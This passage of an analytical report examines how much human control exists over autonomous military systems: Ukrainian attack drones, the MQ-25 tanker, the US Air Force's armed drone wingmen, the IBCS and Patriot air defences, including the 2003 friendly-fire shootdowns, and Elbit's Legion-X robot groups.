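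All of this depends on his word, however. Ukraine has not confirmed the test, but that is weak evidence either way, because its official position is that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person. It is also unclear how anyone knew what the drones had hit, since they were not transmitting. Another drone might have filmed the strikes, or soldiers might have found the bodies later, but only the film would help show which drone attacked whom.

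By autumn 2026 soldiers were speaking more openly. In October Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, headlined a report on the armed forces' use of AI "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator". A speaker quoted with the report marvels that the AI spots a target from a kilometre away and is already marking it with a small square when a person may not even see it.

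This testimony is useful evidence of capability because it suggests that the software finds targets before people do. The square also implies that someone is looking at a screen. That person may still choose whether to attack, and "without an operator" may describe only the flight that follows. But an operator who cannot make out the target has little to rely on except the square.

### Why wreckage seldom settles the matter

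A photograph of a drone rarely shows whether it chose its own target, because the same drone can often operate autonomously or under manual control. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously would look exactly like one under manual control.

Recovered drones are also an unrepresentative sample. A successful attack drone blows itself up, so investigators mostly examine drones that crashed, ran out of power or were stopped by air defences before reaching a target. The drones that provide evidence of capability therefore tend not to be the ones that carried out attacks. An investigator can link a recovered drone to an attack by assuming that the drone used in the attack came from the same batch and ran the same software, but designs can change quickly, as when the V2U's modem was removed within months.

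Radio monitoring can provide some of the missing evidence. If a drone transmits no video on its final approach, its operator probably isn't watching. But monitors would also detect no video if the pilot had locked the target before losing the link, or was steering through a fibre-optic cable. To tell these cases apart, they would have to follow the drone from launch, and they still wouldn't know what orders its crew had loaded beforehand.

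Video of the strike is sometimes more informative. Russia's ZALA has said that its Lancet munitions hit fast-moving targets, including Ukrainian Magura V7 sea drones, and its account suggested that AI played a large part in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike for CSIS thought it looked as if a person was steering. This kind of analysis is a helpful check on the manufacturer's claims, but it works only while software and people fly differently. It can show at most whether a person or software steered the drone, and a different person or system could have chosen the target.

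Small Wars Journal points out that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video feeds. The drone's own memory may then be the only record. An intact V2U drive could in principle show what the software detected, when the drone changed course and whether the crew had stored a target before launch, if the software keeps an unencrypted record of these. Ukrainian specialists have recovered V2U software, and CSIS reports that it contained signs of planned logistics and courier versions. CSIS does not mention a log from an attack.

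## Autonomous flight without a decision to attack: refuelling drones and armed wingmen

The V2U is hard to judge partly because the computer that navigates it may also choose its target. The US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray avoids that problem because it carries no weapon. Boeing is building it to take off from an aircraft carrier, refuel fighters in the air and land back on the ship, mostly by itself.

An aircraft has autonomy in flight if it controls its own movement. It has autonomy in force if it selects and engages targets by itself, as an autonomous weapon does. A system can have one without the other. The MQ-25, a refuelling drone, flies itself but does not attack targets. A landmine does not move, but it explodes without anyone choosing the victim.

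According to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026), the Navy began work on a carrier-based combat drone in 1999 and switched to a refuelling drone in 2016. Its Super Hornet fighters currently have to refuel one another, which takes some of them away from combat missions. The Navy wants each MQ-25 to deliver at least 14,000 pounds (about 6,400 kilograms) of fuel 500 nautical miles from the ship.

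The tanker will still contribute to attacks. Its fuel will let strike fighters fly further, and the Navy expects it to identify and report on surface targets, according to the 2026 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Identifying and reporting targets are early steps in the targeting cycle, but people elsewhere will decide what to do about a ship the tanker reports.

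### What the aircraft does and what its operators command

The first developmental MQ-25A flew for two hours on 25 April 2026 from an airport in Illinois. Boeing (2026) announced that it taxied, took off, flew and landed autonomously, while the U.S. Navy wrote that pilots "controlled the aircraft" from a ground station. Both descriptions fit, because the pilots sent commands and the onboard computer worked out how to carry them out. People had also set the route beforehand, since a photo caption in Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray cleared for low-rate initial production* (2026) describes the aircraft flying a "predetermined mission plan".

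During refuelling, the tanker trails a hose with a basket on the end, and the pilot of the receiving aircraft does the delicate flying needed to steer a probe into the basket. The tanker mainly has to hold a steady course, speed and height, which autopilots do well.

A carrier landing is harder because the deck is short and moving. An aircraft approaching at 65 metres a second covers about 33 metres in half a second. If a pilot's corrections took that long to arrive by radio, the aircraft could miss the wires that stop it on deck. Letting the aircraft land itself removes this delay, even if people supervise the landing closely.

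Operators who send only high-level commands can be very far from the aircraft. In October 2026 the Navy announced that the carrier USS *Ronald Reagan*, at sea in the Pacific, had used a satellite link to control an MQ-25A more than 2,100 miles away at Boeing's site in Illinois. Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026), which carries the Navy's account, does not mention the aircraft flying, so the test is good evidence that the link works but not that a ship can manage a flight.

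| Stage | The aircraft's part | People's part | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi and take-off | Steers and takes off | Send commands | Done from a runway, not from a carrier |
| Route | Follows the plan | Write the plan and send changes | Done |
| Refuelling | Holds steady and trails the hose | The receiving pilot connects | Done in 2021 by an older test aircraft |
| Carrier landing | Flies the approach | Supervise | Still to come |

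### From the 2021 trials to late 2026

The older test aircraft, T1, belongs to Boeing. It first flew in 2019 and first refuelled another aircraft in 2021. A Navy photograph in Defense Daily's *DoD Report Details MQ-25 Costs-Schedule Delays Due To Manufacturing Issues* shows T1 refuelling an F-35C fighter.

These trials were an achievement, but they are weak evidence about the aircraft the Navy is buying. In 2022 the Navy decided to use the T1 data to support its decision on production, but the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, judged the data inadequate. DOT&E's *MQ-25® Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* points out that T1 has a different internal structure, fuel system and communications, and that it flew with a Boeing ground station instead of the Lockheed Martin one that the fleet will use. DOT&E also had not observed the tests. Before the new aircraft's first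 flight, it found too little data to judge whether the MQ-25 would be effective, reliable or able to survive in combat.

The Navy approved initial production of the MQ-25A in May 2026, when Boeing had announced only one flight of the new aircraft. *Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval* (Lobeda, 2026) reports that the first lot is three aircraft, with options for three and then five more. In July, *U.S. Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Completes Second Test Flight* (Satam, 2026) reported a second flight.

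In early 2025 a senior admiral promised a first flight that year and carrier trials in 2026 (Aviation Today, 2026). The carrier trials have slipped too. Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* describes precision-landing and carrier-airspace trials as still ahead. In November, Boeing and the Navy were preparing to send the MQ-25 to a carrier for the first time, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*. The MQ-25 photographed aboard USS *Nimitz* earlier in the year was the old T1 demonstrator (D'Urso, 2026, *MQ-25 Stingray Demonstrator Seen Embarked on USS Nimitz*).

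The Pentagon now expects the MQ-25 to enter service in 2029, four years later than first planned. The Congressional Research Service attributes the delay to production problems, schedule changes and a strike. The Pentagon estimates that the whole programme will cost $19.4 billion for 76 aircraft, or about $256 million each. GAO's estimate, which excludes military construction, is $218 million each, 4 percent more than a year earlier. Both averages include development, so an extra aircraft would cost less. GAO also warns that building aircraft before testing ends could add cost and delay if the tests reveal faults.

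### What can go wrong without a weapon

When an uncrewed aircraft loses its link to its operators, it usually follows instructions loaded before take-off, such as circling or flying home. Flying home may be the wrong choice for a tanker if a fighter far out at sea needs its fuel. If the tanker continues to the meeting point, the fighter can still refuel, but nobody can redirect the tanker if the fighter is late or another aircraft is in the way.

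Refuelling also brings two aircraft within a hose's length of each other. If they get too close, someone has to order a break-away, an emergency manoeuvre to separate them. The receiving pilot can back off without permission, but that may not be enough if the tanker is slowing down.

Suppose the fighter and the tanker are 15 metres apart and closing at three metres a second, so they would collide in five seconds. The fighter pilot takes two seconds to notice and call the ship, the tanker's operator takes two more to respond, and the command takes another half second to arrive. That leaves half a second for the tanker to move. The fighter pilot could save time by commanding the tanker directly, or the tanker could start the manoeuvre itself when its sensors detect danger. But a false alarm might damage the hose or startle the pilot into a collision, and an enemy might try to fake the command.

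Neither DOT&E nor GAO explains who may order an MQ-25 to break away or what the aircraft does when it loses its link. GAO reports that the Navy will not finish testing the system against cyberattack until October 2028, more than two years after the first flight.

A mistake by the autonomous tanker could kill a fighter pilot, but the tanker has no part in deciding whom to attack.

### The same kind of autonomy with missiles

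The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside its piloted fighters, under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A Fury. Both can carry the AIM-120 air-to-air missile. The Air Force approved production of both in June 2026 and plans to buy at least 500 by 2032, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons* (Rogoway, 2026). An Air Force colonel said the jets cost about $28 million each, a third as much as an F-35A fighter.

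The U.S. Air Force states in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. This is control by approval, and it is stricter than Pentagon policy requires.

In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapon programmes, said the tests showed the aircraft could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". His description fits the promise if he meant that an operator orders an attack on a particular aircraft and the drone then moves into position and times the weapon's release. But "parameters" could also mean an area and a type of target, in which case the pilot would control the attack through limits set beforehand and the drone would choose which aircraft to fire at. The rest of the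 release makes the first reading more likely, but the Air Force could settle the matter by publishing which parameters a pilot may set.

### What the missile tests have shown

The YFQ-44A fired first, in a test that General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, revealed in July 2026. In Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), an Anduril executive said the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and the company's Lattice software received a target track, a record of an object's position and movement. An operator then told the aircraft to engage the target, and it fired. The YFQ-42A fired its own AIM-120 over the China Lake range in November, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026).

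According to Anduril, a person approved the attack, as the Air Force promises. Both missiles were real, but both targets existed only as data. Stassis (2026), in Military Times, confirms this for the later shot. The tests therefore provide no evidence that the system can tell an enemy fighter from a friendly one or an airliner. Australia went further in December 2025, when its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a similar uncrewed aircraft, hit a flying target drone with the same type of missile.

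Even if the drone hit a real target, showing how much control the operator had would require the Air Force to publish what the operator could see, how long the drone waited between the order and the shot, and whether the operator could cancel in between. The wait matters because a target flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in a minute. If the tracking software mistakes another aircraft for the target in that time, the drone could fire at an aircraft that nobody approved.

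Other tests concerned who gives the commands. In April 2026 an Air Force unit flew the YFQ-44A without Anduril's engineers or test pilots at the controls, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. By October an F-22 pilot had directed one from the air (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). Moving control into a cockpit could shorten the radio link and make it harder to jam. But a pilot who is also flying a fighter may have less attention for checking a target than someone at a desk.

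The most serious known failure was on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. The Air Force and General Atomics traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Nobody was hurt, and flights resumed about six weeks later with new software. The same calculation matters when the aircraft releases a missile weighing about 150 kilograms, so it was sensible to fix the fault before the November shot. The crash was a flight-safety failure and gives no reason to think that the drone would attack without approval.

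The Air Force also says that the operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times", which nobody can guarantee under jamming. Under that promise, if the link fails before an operator has approved a shot, the drone must hold its fire. Jamming is therefore an effective defence against the drone, which gives the Air Force the same reason to loosen the rule as drone makers in Ukraine have. If the link fails after approval but before the shot, the promise doesn't specify whether the drone should fire.

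### Which facts bear on control over force

| Fact about the aircraft | Bearing on control over force |
|---|---|
| It taxis, takes off and lands by itself | None |
| It carries missiles inside its body | None, though this makes it harder to detect by radar |
| It chooses its own route and position | Some, because this affects which targets are in range and how long the operator has to decide |
| Software finds and labels the targets | A great deal, if the operator has no other evidence |
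| An operator approves each shot, or only sets parameters | Decisive, because this settles whether a person chooses the target |
| It can fire after losing its link | Decisive for whether anyone can still cancel an approved attack |

Letting software choose the route is harmless in a tanker, but in an armed drone it can affect the decision to attack. Suppose a CCA moves close to an unidentified aircraft to get a better shot. The other aircraft may now be able to fire on it within seconds, so the operator has to approve the attack quickly or risk losing the drone. The operator still makes the decision, but has little time for it because of the route the software chose.

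## Attack unless a person objects: the Integrated Battle Command System

An armed drone's operator who runs out of time can withhold approval and, at worst, lose the drone, but if soldiers defending an airbase do nothing, the incoming missiles will arrive. Some air defence weapons can therefore fire unless a person objects, as the Phalanx gun does in its automatic mode. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), made by Northrop Grumman, can apply the same kind of control to many radars and launchers at once.

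IBCS is a command and control system, the equipment and software that commanders use to see a battle and direct forces. It has no radar or missiles of its own.

### Why one battery's radar was not enough

Patriot, which entered service in the 1980s, is the Army's main medium-range system against aircraft and missiles. A Patriot battery has several launchers, a truck-mounted control station and its own radar, which it uses to aim its missiles. The radar watches only one sector of the sky (U.S. Army, 2020), so a cruise missile can approach from behind it. A crew can receive tracks from other units over data links, but each type of equipment has its own interfaces, which limits what the units can share.

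The control station is also a weak point. If an attack destroys it, the whole battery is out of action even if the radar and launchers still work. William Lamb, a Northrop executive and former Army air defence officer, made this point in TWZ's *How The Army Will Use Its Super Integrated Air Defense System*.

IBCS separates the radar, the launcher and the control station, and connects each to a common network. The U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* gives the principle as "any sensor, best weapon". Soldiers work in an engagement operations centre, a truck-mounted shelter with two workstations, and can set up to ten more workstations in a tent beside it. Relays with radios, computers and 30-metre masts carry the fire-control network between the centres, radars and launchers.

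Lamb says a battalion will have six operations centres and 12 relays. Every centre has the same picture of the sky, so if one is lost, the others can continue the battle.

### One missile from detection to interception

In November 2023 the Army tested this arrangement at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. IBCS guided a Patriot PAC-3 missile into a mock cruise missile without using a Patriot radar. The data came from three Sentinels, short-range surveillance radars that were not designed to work with Patriot.

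The system starts with sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one track for each object. The software first has to determine which readings come from the same object. If it treats two radars' readings of one aircraft as two aircraft, the crew sees an aircraft that does not exist. If it merges a missile with an airliner flying near it, the missile disappears from the screen.

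The software can then combine the matching readings and give the more accurate radar more weight. Suppose one radar typically misplaces an object by 100 metres and another by 50. The standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its error, so the better radar counts for 80 percent:

Combined error = 1 ÷ √(1/100² + 1/50²) ≈ 45 metres

The combined track is more accurate than either radar's alone, but only if the radars' errors are independent and random. If soldiers have set up the better radar wrongly, so that it places everything 200 metres too far north, the combined track will be 160 metres too far north, and every operations centre will show it there.

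The next step is identification. The Army distinguishes between classifying an object, for example as a cruise missile, and deciding whether it is friendly or hostile. Speed, height and flight path help with both. A ballistic missile's arc is so distinctive that the Army recommends basing the rules for attacking one on its trajectory. Aircraft are harder to identify because both sides may fly the same model. Air defence units therefore send out a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers display the results as icons on the crew's screen, so an operator sees a symbol for a missile rather than a picture of one.

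The system then works out what the missile is heading for and when it will arrive, and matches it with a launcher. The choice of weapon affects cost as well as safety. Lamb said nobody would want to use a multi-million-dollar Patriot interceptor on a $500 drone. At the time of his interview, IBCS did not yet handle small drones, and the Army planned to add that ability from a separate system.

After launch, the interceptor needs updates on where its target is going. A Patriot radar normally sends them, which forces crews to keep launchers near it. In the 2023 test, a separate antenna sent the updates, and the interceptor's own radar could guide the last part of the flight. The crew then assesses the result and, if there is time, fires again.

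### Fixed rules and machine learning

None of these steps requires machine learning, because engineers can write them all as explicit rules. Tracking software can predict where an object will be at the next radar sweep, compare the prediction with the new reading and correct the track. A program can choose a launcher by comparing ranges, arrival times and the number of interceptors left. Automatic launch needs only one more rule, to fire when a track meets the conditions for a hostile target.

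Machine learning could be most useful in identification. A program trained on thousands of radar echoes might separate drones from birds better than hand-written rules, but it might fail on a drone unlike any in its training data.

According to Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System*, Northrop wants to improve the AI in IBCS, which suggests that the company considers some of the existing software to be AI. One tool, the Integrated Defense Designer, could work by ordinary optimisation. A company spokesperson has said it contains "a number of algorithms" that recommend where to place equipment for the best coverage.

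The Army's plans go further. In October 2025, Army general Frank Lozano told Defense One (2025) that "AI-enabled fire control" and "even minimal manning" in some operations centres would be key to winning future air defence battles. Defense One's reporter noted that people who have relied on AI to watch the battlefield must catch up on events before they can make a decision. An operator who starts paying attention only after the software has chosen a target may have just a few seconds to catch up.

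### What "unless you deny it" means

At an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2025, the Northrop spokesperson told Army Technology that users could put IBCS in "almost a semi autonomous mode", in which it makes recommendations and "is going to launch on its own, unless you deny it".

A person controls this system by vetoing its attacks, so the term "semi autonomous" understates its autonomy. If IBCS selects a target and launches without waiting for a person's answer, it and its missiles count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's directive.

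The option is much older than IBCS. A 1987 U.S. Army manual describes Patriot as the first fully automated, software-driven American air defence weapon, with automatic and semiautomatic engagement modes. Identification could also be automatic or manual. With automatic identification and semiautomatic engagement, the software labels the track but a person still has to order the shot. If both are automatic, the software can label an aircraft as hostile and fire at it unless someone intervenes.

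The Army's 2020 field manual confirms that automatic engagement was still part of its doctrine. The manual includes an order called "engage hold", which prevents Patriot, or the longer-range THAAD system, from automatically engaging a particular target. The order would make no sense if a person always had to approve the shot. But the manual describes IBCS as still in development, so it is evidence of how the Army controls Patriot missiles and doesn't establish which modes IBCS crews may use.

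The manual describes a stricter practice for aircraft than the spokesperson's remark suggests. Patriot crews typically attack aircraft on orders that a higher headquarters sends by voice or data link. This is control by approval, although the person who approves the attack may be far from the launcher.

Commanders can loosen this control in two ways. One is to change who decides:

- In centralised control, a higher headquarters must authorise each attack.
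- In decentralised control, the headquarters watches and intervenes only when it sees a problem, such as an imminent attack on a friendly aircraft.
- In "autonomous operations", a unit has lost all contact with its headquarters, and its own commander decides.

In the last of these, "autonomous" means that a crew is operating without a headquarters, and people may still approve every shot.

The other way is to change which targets units may attack. Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", the normal setting, they may attack targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may attack anything not positively identified as friendly, so a broken transponder puts a friendly aircraft in much more danger.

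The spokesperson's statement is therefore credible about what IBCS can do, but it is weak evidence of how the Army uses the system. A crew facing a volley of ballistic missiles would have good reason to switch to automatic mode, but if friendly aircraft were overhead, established practice would favour having a person approve each attack.

"Deny" also does not specify what happens to a missile already flying. The Army has three orders for stopping an attack, and only one applies to missiles in flight.

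| Order | What it stops | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Engage hold | Automatic engagement of one target | Continue to the target |
| Cease fire | The firing sequence against one target | Continue to the target |
| Hold fire | Firing, in an emergency | Must not intercept, "if technically possible" |

An operator who realises five seconds after launch that the target is a friendly jet therefore needs to order "hold fire", because the other two orders would not stop a missile already in flight. Even "hold fire" works only if the missile can receive and obey the command in time.

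### A minute to decide about 12 missiles

A veto's value depends largely on how long the operator has to use it. In a hypothetical example, a radar detects a cruise missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second, which means it will arrive in 120 seconds. That distance is plausible for a missile flying 30 metres above flat ground, because the curve of the Earth hides it from a ground radar until then.

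The system needs 20 seconds to form a reliable track, and the interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves 60 seconds for a decision. If 12 missiles arrive together and one person handles them all, that person has an average of five seconds to decide on each missile.

| Situation | Time to arrival | Time left to decide | Time for each of 12 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at 30 km | 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 seconds |
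| Detected at 30 km, with 30 seconds kept for a second shot | 120 seconds | 30 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Detected at 60 km by a radar further forward | 240 seconds | 180 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Detected at 30 km, flying twice as fast | 60 seconds | None | None |

Suppose the operator needs ten seconds to check a track properly, and so can check only six of the 12 in the basic case. If the operator must approve each launch, the system launches no interceptors at the other six, and they get through. If the operator has a veto instead, the system launches at all 12, including the six nobody has checked.

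Both forms of control give the operator the same amount of time, but running out of time leads to different mistakes under each. If one of the 12 tracks is a friendly aircraft and the operator checks them in random order, there is a 50 percent chance that the system will fire at it unchecked. The operator can reduce that risk by starting with the most doubtful tracks, provided the software marks them.

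IBCS can help in two ways. In the example, a radar 30 kilometres in front of the base triples the decision time, and a second operator would let the crew check all 12 tracks even without the extra warning. The ten workstations need people to staff them, so Lozano's minimal manning would reduce their benefit.

A crew could also, for example, let the system attack ballistic missiles unless a person objects, but require a person's approval before it attacks anything that might be an aircraft. The software would then have to distinguish missiles from aircraft, which Patriot failed to do in 2003.

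### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery without injuring anyone. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the F-16.

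The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defence, examined the incidents after the war. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in Iraq, not aircraft. It was also allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In the two fatal incidents, it classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

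The board could not establish the exact causes, partly because too little data survived, but it identified three failings. The first was that Mode IV, the version of IFF in use, performed "very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

Another problem was that Patriot batteries were isolated. Patriot, warships and radar aircraft had inadequate communication links and could not adequately match tracks from different sensors, though planners tended to assume that they shared information. A battery's closest contact was its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that link was weak.

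The board also criticised how crews operated Patriot. The procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

A system can be right almost every time and still be dangerous. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one per 20,500. But it engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls the rate unacceptable.

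If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, the two aircraft would have made up about 0.2 percent of engagements. The software would have looked far more reliable, although the same three people would have died. Readers can therefore learn little from a percentage of correct engagements unless testers also report how many friendly aircraft were flying nearby.

Training added to the problem. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking other air traffic had "atrophied". An operator with a formal right to veto an attack may not use it if years of training have made other aircraft seem unimportant.

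The Defense Science Board recommended repairing IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving the links between air defence systems and giving operators more control over major actions. This last change would require new software, displays and training. In December 2004 the U.S. Army said it had already improved Patriot with new hardware and software and revised tactics.

The board expected a US-European system called MEADS, with three radars that could see in every direction, to absorb Patriot by about 2015. Patriot instead remained in service, and IBCS is now meant to connect it to other sensors.

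### Would fused data have prevented the shootdowns?

Combining data from many sensors is the most direct remedy for a battery's isolation. A battery working alone may first detect a jet when it is already close, and has to judge it from a few seconds of movement. A network could have tracked the same jet since it took off from a friendly base. Twenty minutes of level flight would also be strong evidence that it was not a ballistic missile.

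However, jamming or an attack on the relays could cut a crew off from the network and leave it with only its own radar. The Army has rules for "autonomous operations" because units do lose contact. A crew in that position needs the skills that Patriot operators had lost by 2003, but it will have had less practice at them if it normally relies on the shared picture.

If an aircraft's IFF transponder fails, combining tracks from many radars can locate the aircraft precisely but can't show whose it is. IBCS can also use other evidence, including Link 16, a military data network over which friendly aircraft can report their own positions. But an aircraft that has lost both its radios and its transponder may be unable to identify itself through either IFF or Link 16.

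A shared picture can also spread a mistake. In 2003 a battery's wrong classification could mislead its own crew. If IBCS labels a friendly jet as a missile, the label can appear in every operations centre, and any launcher in range might fire at the jet. A second crew may take the label as confirmation, although it comes from the same classification the first crew saw. It would be safer to show operators which sensor or rule produced the label and whether any other evidence contradicts it.

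The better tracks from fusion should leave fewer wrong launches for an operator to stop, but fusion does not change the largely automatic procedure that the board criticised. In the mode the Northrop spokesperson described, the system still launches unless the operator objects. An operator who has seen the software choose correctly many times may be slower to question its next choice, which is a form of automation bias.

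The board recommended more operator control, which suits a sky full of friendly aircraft, while automatic launch suits a large missile attack when few friendly aircraft are nearby. The board warned that a future war could combine a large missile attack with many friendly aircraft. Neither setting would then be safe for every track. *Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the long experience with Patriot as a guide for armed forces adopting more sophisticated autonomous systems.

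### What the tests have measured

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has examined IBCS for several years, but most of its conclusions are classified. The Army ran the first operational test from August 2021 to October 2022, with three missile flights, live aircraft and simulated battles. In *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, DOT&E judged the testing adequate to evaluate the system and told the Army to correct the deficiencies. It put the results in a classified report. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in April 2023. A year later, DOT&E had not changed its evaluation and again told the Army to complete and demonstrate the corrections.

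The flight tests are good evidence that IBCS can connect equipment from different sources. In July 2021 it tracked and engaged a mock cruise missile using Army, Air Force and Marine Corps sensors, according to the Department of Defense. On 2 October 2025 soldiers of the 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery Regiment used it against two manoeuvring cruise missile targets in what Pierce's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (2025) calls a "contested environment". The soldiers hit both targets with their first shots, according to Army Recognition's *Inside How U.S. Army’s New Integrated Battle Command System Counters Air and* (2025). Northrop Grumman's *Integrated battle command system intercepts cruise missiles in key test* (2025) reports that US Navy participants were also connected to the system.

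In July 2026 Northrop reported the system's 34th successful test in a row, in a release carried by WebWire as *Tested and Trusted*. The record is impressive, but a system that failed an average of one test in 12 would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing 34 in a row. The tests also used different software versions and equipment, so they are not 34 trials of the same system.

An interception test is a poor measure of how well operators use the veto. If every incoming object is a target, an operator who never objects gets a perfect score. To test the veto, the Army would have to mix in friendly aircraft, some with faulty transponders, and count how many wrong launches the operators stopped and how many correct launches they blocked. The operational tests included extended periods with live aircraft, which may have provided some of this information, but the Army has not released these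 counts.

IBCS entered service while this testing continued. Poland chose it in 2017, signed a contract in 2019 and declared initial operational capability in December 2024. It plans to use IBCS with Patriot and with about 23 batteries of shorter-range missiles. Army Technology dates the American initial operational capability to April 2023, but according to DOT&E, the approval at that time covered only a test battalion in the continental United States.

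By October 2025, new production hardware was on its way to Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to Northrop's announcement in EDR Magazine's *Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test* (2025). The follow-on operational test, which began in June 2025, would help inform the decision to field IBCS in those regions, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The hardware therefore began shipping before the testers had reported their conclusions.

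The Army described the October flight as the culmination of that test, but DOT&E still expected more work in early 2026. Faults in the tools meant to simulate realistic attacks delayed the start of the test, and the Army had to repeat part of it because it had not fully fixed those faults. DOT&E had recommended better simulations in each of its three previous annual reports. The Army needs them because it cannot fire dozens of real missiles at a battalion to test the crew, and the crew would have the strongest reason to let IBCS launch by itself during an attack on that scale.

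## One operator, many machines: Legion-X and the control of mixed groups of robots

A group of drones and ground robots is harder to supervise than the parked launchers that an IBCS crew oversees, because each machine moves and has a different view. In January 2026, American forces still usually assigned at least one trained operator to each drone, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

Legion-X, from the Israeli company Elbit Systems, lets one operator give a task to a mixed group of aircraft and ground vehicles without steering any of them. Elbit launched it in June 2022 at Eurosatory, an arms fair in Paris.

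### Dividing a task among ten drones

To plan a mission, the operator chooses a mission type, defines an area and gives each machine a role from a set list, Williams reported for Janes in *Eurosatory 2022* (2022). The software then plots the routes. The operator can add no-fly zones, set flight heights and mark ground that the vehicles must avoid. Elbit Systems' brochure for the software, *Legion-X AM-PM*, says that the program also recommends which machines to use and that the operator can change the plan by hand.

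Elbit Systems' *Scan and Discover* describes a kit of ten drones for searching one square kilometre. Eight are observers, and two are target-acquisition drones, which track an object and work out its position. The drones fly in two shifts, so four observers and one target-acquisition drone are in the air at a time. When a battery runs low, the software sends a replacement.

If the software divides the area equally, each observer searches a square 500 metres on a side. An observer that flies at ten metres a second, with a camera covering a strip 50 metres wide, would need ten passes, or about eight minutes, to cover its square once. The operator's information about any street corner could therefore be eight minutes old, which is enough reason to send a drone back for another look before approving an attack there.

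The machines share detections over a common network. When an observer finds a vehicle, it can send one message to the operator's tablet and the other machines, so a ground robot can react to something its own camera hasn't detected. The shared detections form a local version of the battlefield picture that Ukraine's Delta software gives a whole army. Some kits also assign machines different tasks according to their sensors. Elbit Systems' *Tactical Force Protection* describes a kit for protecting troops from drones, in which aircraft with radar watch the sky and others with cameras track detected objects.

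### Where target recognition comes in

Automatic target recognition starts while the observers are searching, before the operator has looked at anything, so it largely determines what the operator will be asked to judge. The operator can reject the suggestion if the software labels a farmer as a fighter, but if it misses a family in a courtyard, the operator may approve a strike next door without knowing that they are there.

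The kit described in Elbit Systems' *Urban Warfare* adds weapons. It has a six-wheeled robot called Rook with a remotely operated weapon, and two drones that each carry three small attack drones called Lanius. Elbit states that these "robotic strikers require human approval" before they attack.

Lanius weighs 1.25 kilograms, flies for seven minutes and can find its own way into a building through a door or window. According to Lappin's *Elbit launches Lanius search-and-attack quadcopter*, Elbit says the drone can identify hostile people autonomously but can attack only with an operator's approval. A camera may pick out a person and perhaps a rifle, but it is harder to tell whether that person is hostile, since a fighter who has decided to surrender may still be carrying the rifle.

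Elbit's promotional video shows why the timing of the approval matters. A Lanius lands and waits outside a closed door. When someone walks out, it flies at them and explodes. An operator who approved the attack before the door opened would have approved it against whoever came out, while one who waited to see the person would have had only moments to identify them.

Walls also weaken radio signals. Elbit says its onboard software can carry on with a mission without a constant connection to the operator. This is useful and fairly harmless when a drone is mapping rooms. But like the US Air Force's armed wingmen, a Lanius that loses its link before the operator approves an attack would have to hold off, and it has at most seven minutes of battery to regain the link. Elbit does not explain in its brochures what the drone does in the meantime.

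### Two staged demonstrations

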